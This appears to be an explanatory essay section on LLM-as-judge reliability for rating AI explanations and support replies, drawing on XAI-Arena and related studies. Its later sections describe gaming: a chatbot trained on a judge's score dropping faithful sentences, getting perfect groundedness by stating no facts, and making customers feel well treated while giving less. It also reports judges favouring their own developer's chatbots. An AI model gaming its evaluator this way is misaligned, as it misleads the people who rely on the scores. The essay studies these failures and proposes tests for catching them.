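*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities. The explanations came from standard methods for explaining predictions, such as whether a telecom customer will leave. Some methods list the details that pushed the prediction up or down, and one, DiCE, gives counterfactuals. The judge rated transparency directly, using the question "How clearly are the ML model's inner workings revealed?", and rated faithfulness by how closely the explanation reflects the ML model's real reasoning.

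Forty-eight people rated six explanations of a prediction about one telecom customer. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with theirs on the four explanations that contained only text. Across the 32 combinations of explanation and quality, the judge's average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with people's. For transparency alone, the correlation was 1.000.

The perfect score comes from only four explanations. Two raters who order four things at random will produce the same order one time in 24. With eight qualities, the chance that at least one reaches 1.000 by luck is about 29%, if the qualities are independent. Faithfulness scored 0.800, which is the score when two raters' orders differ only by one swapped pair of neighbours. Actionability scored −0.894, almost a complete reversal. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these separate figures exploratory.

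The overall correlation of 0.693 needs care too, because it combines all eight qualities. If people and the judge both generally rate explanations higher for clarity than for transparency, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which explanation is the most transparent.

The judge models agreed fairly well about transparency. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4 repeated the ratings, the correlations between the three pairs of judges were 0.673, 0.597 and 0.570. But Claude and Mistral agreed no better than chance on how understandable the explanations were overall (correlation −0.015).

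The three judge models agreed about how well explanations reveal a model's inner workings but not about readability, which seems odd. This may be because the prompt names the type of model and the explanation method. GPT-5.4 rated explanations of logistic regression, a simple and well-understood technique, 1.57 points higher for transparency than explanations of neural networks. A judge could produce that difference from general knowledge of the two techniques, without studying the explanations. If a support team's prompt described its chatbot as "rule-based" or "fully auditable", that description could affect its scores in the same way.

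The judge's faithfulness ratings had a correlation of only −0.127 with the results of an actual test. For two of the methods, the researchers removed the details that an explanation had ranked as most important and measured how much the prediction changed. A similar test for the headset chatbot would be to remove the repair-first instruction and see whether its suggestion changes. The ratings matched measures of stability much better, with correlations from 0.664 to 0.749, but a stable explanation can still be wrong about the cause.

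### What makes raters agree?

Training seems to improve agreement a great deal. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) first asked online crowd workers to rate how informative and clear explanations were. The workers' alpha was 0.139, even though they all had strong records on the platform. The researchers then hired graduate students, showed them examples of good, middling and poor explanations, and required them to get nine out of ten test questions right. Their alpha was 0.721. The two groups differed in more than training, so the examples and the test may not explain all of the improvement.

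ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, rated the same explanations three times, with an agreement score of 0.743. The ratings were consistent but not independent, because a single model can repeat the same mistake each time.

The spread of quality matters in real data too, not just in the invented batches above. ChatGPT's ratings matched the students' less well on explanations of why a social-media post was hateful, where many scores fell between 4 and 7. When Huang and colleagues reduced the ratings for these explanations to high or low, ChatGPT's F1 scores were 0.97 for informativeness and 0.95 for clarity, where 1 is perfect. But both were within 0.01 of a simple baseline's scores, so they are little evidence of good judgement.

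Agreement also depends on how concrete an item is. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compares human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 telecom and retail conversations. For turn efficiency, or how economically a conversation uses its turns, the human and model averages were within about 25% of each other. On two safety measures in the telecom conversations, the human averages were roughly three to six times as high as the models'.

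Singh and colleagues think the wording about hand-offs caused much of the trouble. When a customer has a locked SIM card, passing the case to a human may be safe and correct, but the judges sometimes credited a chatbot for this and sometimes penalised it for leaving the task unfinished. A transparency rubric could have the same problem if it doesn't define whether "I don't know why this happened, but a manager can look into it" counts as an honest answer or a failure to answer.

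The human scores in that comparison also have flaws. Some of one annotator's average recall scores are above 1, which is impossible because recall is a proportion. Another annotator's retail scores are identical in all three versions of the test. The annotators' averages correlated at 0.903 and 0.975, but these figures compare averages over whole sets of conversations. Two raters who each fail three replies out of ten have the same average even if they fail completely different replies.

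Finally, raters may agree because they all lack the same evidence. Suppose three raters give the headset reply a 5 for faithfulness. If one of them then reads the trace and the rerun results and lowers the score to 2, agreement falls but the scoring improves. Evaluators should give every rater the trace before measuring agreement on faithfulness, or rename the item.

### Reasons that contain no information

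In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. Sometimes the person added "because I have to make copies". This explains nothing, since nobody uses a photocopier for any other purpose, but people agreed more often than when they heard no reason. The empty reason stopped helping when the favour was bigger. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) cites the experiment and a 1985 follow-up by Valerie Folkes, which she described as a partial replication.

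In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested placebic explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content. Thirty people used a software prototype that recommended food and gave them a real explanation, a placebic one or none. They report that placebic explanations may produce levels of trust similar to those from real ones.

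A study with about ten people in each group will miss even a difference of one standard deviation nearly half the time, so similar trust in the two groups doesn't show that the explanations worked equally well.

Other experiments suggest that poor explanations can backfire:

- Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it gave none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition.
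- Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image-recognition system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.
- *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that adding explanations lowered trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time. For a classifier that was right 76% of the time, nonsensical explanations led to the most mistrust.

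These results are compatible with the photocopier study if people skim reasons that look normal but notice ones that look strange. Someone who can guess the winner of a song contest, or see what is in a picture, can also rely on their own opinion, which a support customer often doesn't have. "Because a repair is the right option for your case" looks normal, and most customers can't tell whether it is true. But a customer who wants a refund has much more at stake than someone waiting a minute at a photocopier, and may read the reason more carefully.

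The next table applies some typical scoring questions to that empty reason and to the original headset reply.

| Question | Original: "because the refund window has closed" | Empty: "because a repair is the right option for your case" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it clear? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it give a reason? | Yes | It appears to |
| Do the records support its factual claims? | Yes, 1 of 1 | It makes no claim that the records could settle |
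| Can the customer check it? | Yes, against the policy and receipt | No |
| Does it help people predict what happens on day 20? | No, it misleads them | No, but it probably doesn't mislead them |

An empty reason can therefore do well on the first two questions, and its groundedness score is 0 ÷ 0 because it makes no claims to check. If a scoring tool gives full marks whenever it finds no unsupported claims, a chatbot can get a perfect groundedness score by never stating a fact. More than half of CARRE's explanations contained nothing that the checking script could test. The tool should report such explanations separately.

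In the last row, the more specific reply is misleading. A rubric that rewards specific reasons will give the empty reply a low score, but it could also lead chatbots to give specific reasons that are misleading.

### Do judges reward length, confidence or familiar writing?

Ng and colleagues found that conversations in which the chatbot wrote more words got lower scores, when they compared conversations with the same chatbot and allowed for the difficulty of each case. This is the opposite of the common worry that judge models mistake long answers for good ones. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, twice as many words went with a drop of about 0.4 points for interactional justice and 0.16 for procedural justice.

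This doesn't settle the question for single replies, because the researchers counted words over the whole conversation, and conversations that are going badly tend to run longer. The chatbots were also told to keep each message between 20 and 80 words, so the judge rarely saw a long one. A better test would take one reply, add a paragraph that says nothing new, and score both versions.

In XAI-Arena, GPT-5.4 rated explanations higher on all eight qualities, including faithfulness, when a chart accompanied the text. A chart may well make an explanation easier to follow, but it can't change whether the explanation matches the model's reasoning.

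As for confidence, the PersonaChatBench judge gave full credit to an unsupported claim about a system error, but that is a single case.

Judges also give higher scores to chatbots from their own developer. Ng and colleagues compared each of four judges with the other three, after adjusting for how strict each one was. Each judge's scores exceeded the others' by the most when the chatbot came from its own developer. The effect was smallest for GPT-5 (0.09 standard deviations) and largest for Llama 3.3 70B (0.27). A company that uses one developer's model for both its chatbot and its judge can expect slightly inflated scores.

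### Training a chatbot on its own score

A company can use an automatic score to train its chatbot. Ng and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small model. They first trained it to imitate conversations that had scored at least 3 on every kind of justice. Then they had it write five versions of various replies, picked pairs in which one version was better, and trained it to prefer the better one.

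| | Interactional | Procedural | Distributive | Simulated customers who accepted | Average goodwill offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 2.85 | 2.76 | 3.23 | 78.6% | $86.25 |
| After imitation | 3.39 | 3.34 | 3.68 | 90.7% | $51.05 |
| After preference training | 3.69 | 3.46 | 3.60 | 95.8% | $44.59 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 3.11 | 3.37 | 3.84 | 94.7% | $57.95 |

The small model finished with a higher overall average than GPT-5 (3.58 against 3.44). It offered about half as much goodwill as before, and more of its customers accepted the result. That is very good for a company and may be good for customers too, since the original model often offered money before identifying the problem.

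But the model would get the same figures if it had learned to make people feel well treated while giving them less. In the second stage, its score for interactional justice rose by 0.30, while its score for distributive justice, the fairness of the outcome, fell by 0.08. The fall is no larger than the usual variation between runs, so it may be chance. GPT-5 still has a clear lead on distributive justice, but the plain average doesn't show this lead.

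GPT-5 was also the main judge, and it simulated the customer in the main tests. The training may therefore have taught the small model to produce output that GPT-5 rates highly but people might not. Ng and colleagues reduced this risk by screening the training examples by hand at both stages. They didn't report human ratings of the finished model, which would have been the most direct check.

In the headset case, suppose the shop trains its chatbot on transparency scores from a judge that never sees the trace. The judge would give no faithfulness credit for the sentence "Even within those 30 days, we offer a repair before any refund", because it doesn't know that the instruction exists. It may also mark the reply down slightly for length, or for raising something the customer didn't ask about. Over thousands of comparisons, the chatbot would learn to leave the sentence out. Its score would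 rise as its explanations became less faithful, even though nobody at the shop wanted that.

Even if the judge agreed well with people before the training, the shop would have to measure agreement again on the trained chatbot's replies. The earlier figure would describe only ordinary replies, whereas training steers the chatbot towards replies that the judge scores highly. If the judge gives high scores to any replies that a well-informed person would not, training will tend to make those replies more common.

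### Which remedies have been tested?

Using several judges from different developers helps reduce favouritism. In ServiceBench, the four judges ranked the chatbots in broadly the same order. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest scores when averaged across the judges.

Simpler scales also help. ChatGPT matched the trained students better when it sorted explanations into two or three levels of quality than when it used all seven points. It also did better when it compared two explanations directly, and when the prompt included similar examples. For a support reply, a yes-or-no question such as "Does it mention every instruction that limited the options?" is probably safer than a rating of transparency from 1 to 7.

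A company can rescale a judge's scores to match human ones, which helps if the judge scores replies too high or too low but not if it ranks them in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues propose a separate correction for each measure but don't test it. Their figures suggest that it would work better for the retail conversations, where GPT-5's average scores across ten measures had a correlation of 0.943 with people's, than for the telecom ones, where the correlation was 0.592.

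None of these studies planted replies with known faults among the real support replies, but the experiments on placebic explanations suggest a way to do it. A shop could mix in some empty reasons, some specific but invented ones, and some true ones that leave out the main cause, like the headset reply. If the judge scores any of these groups as highly as full and faithful replies, the shop shouldn't train its chatbot on that judge. The test takes little work because the shop only has to write the replies once, though it can repeat the test with new examples whenever it changes the judge or the prompt.
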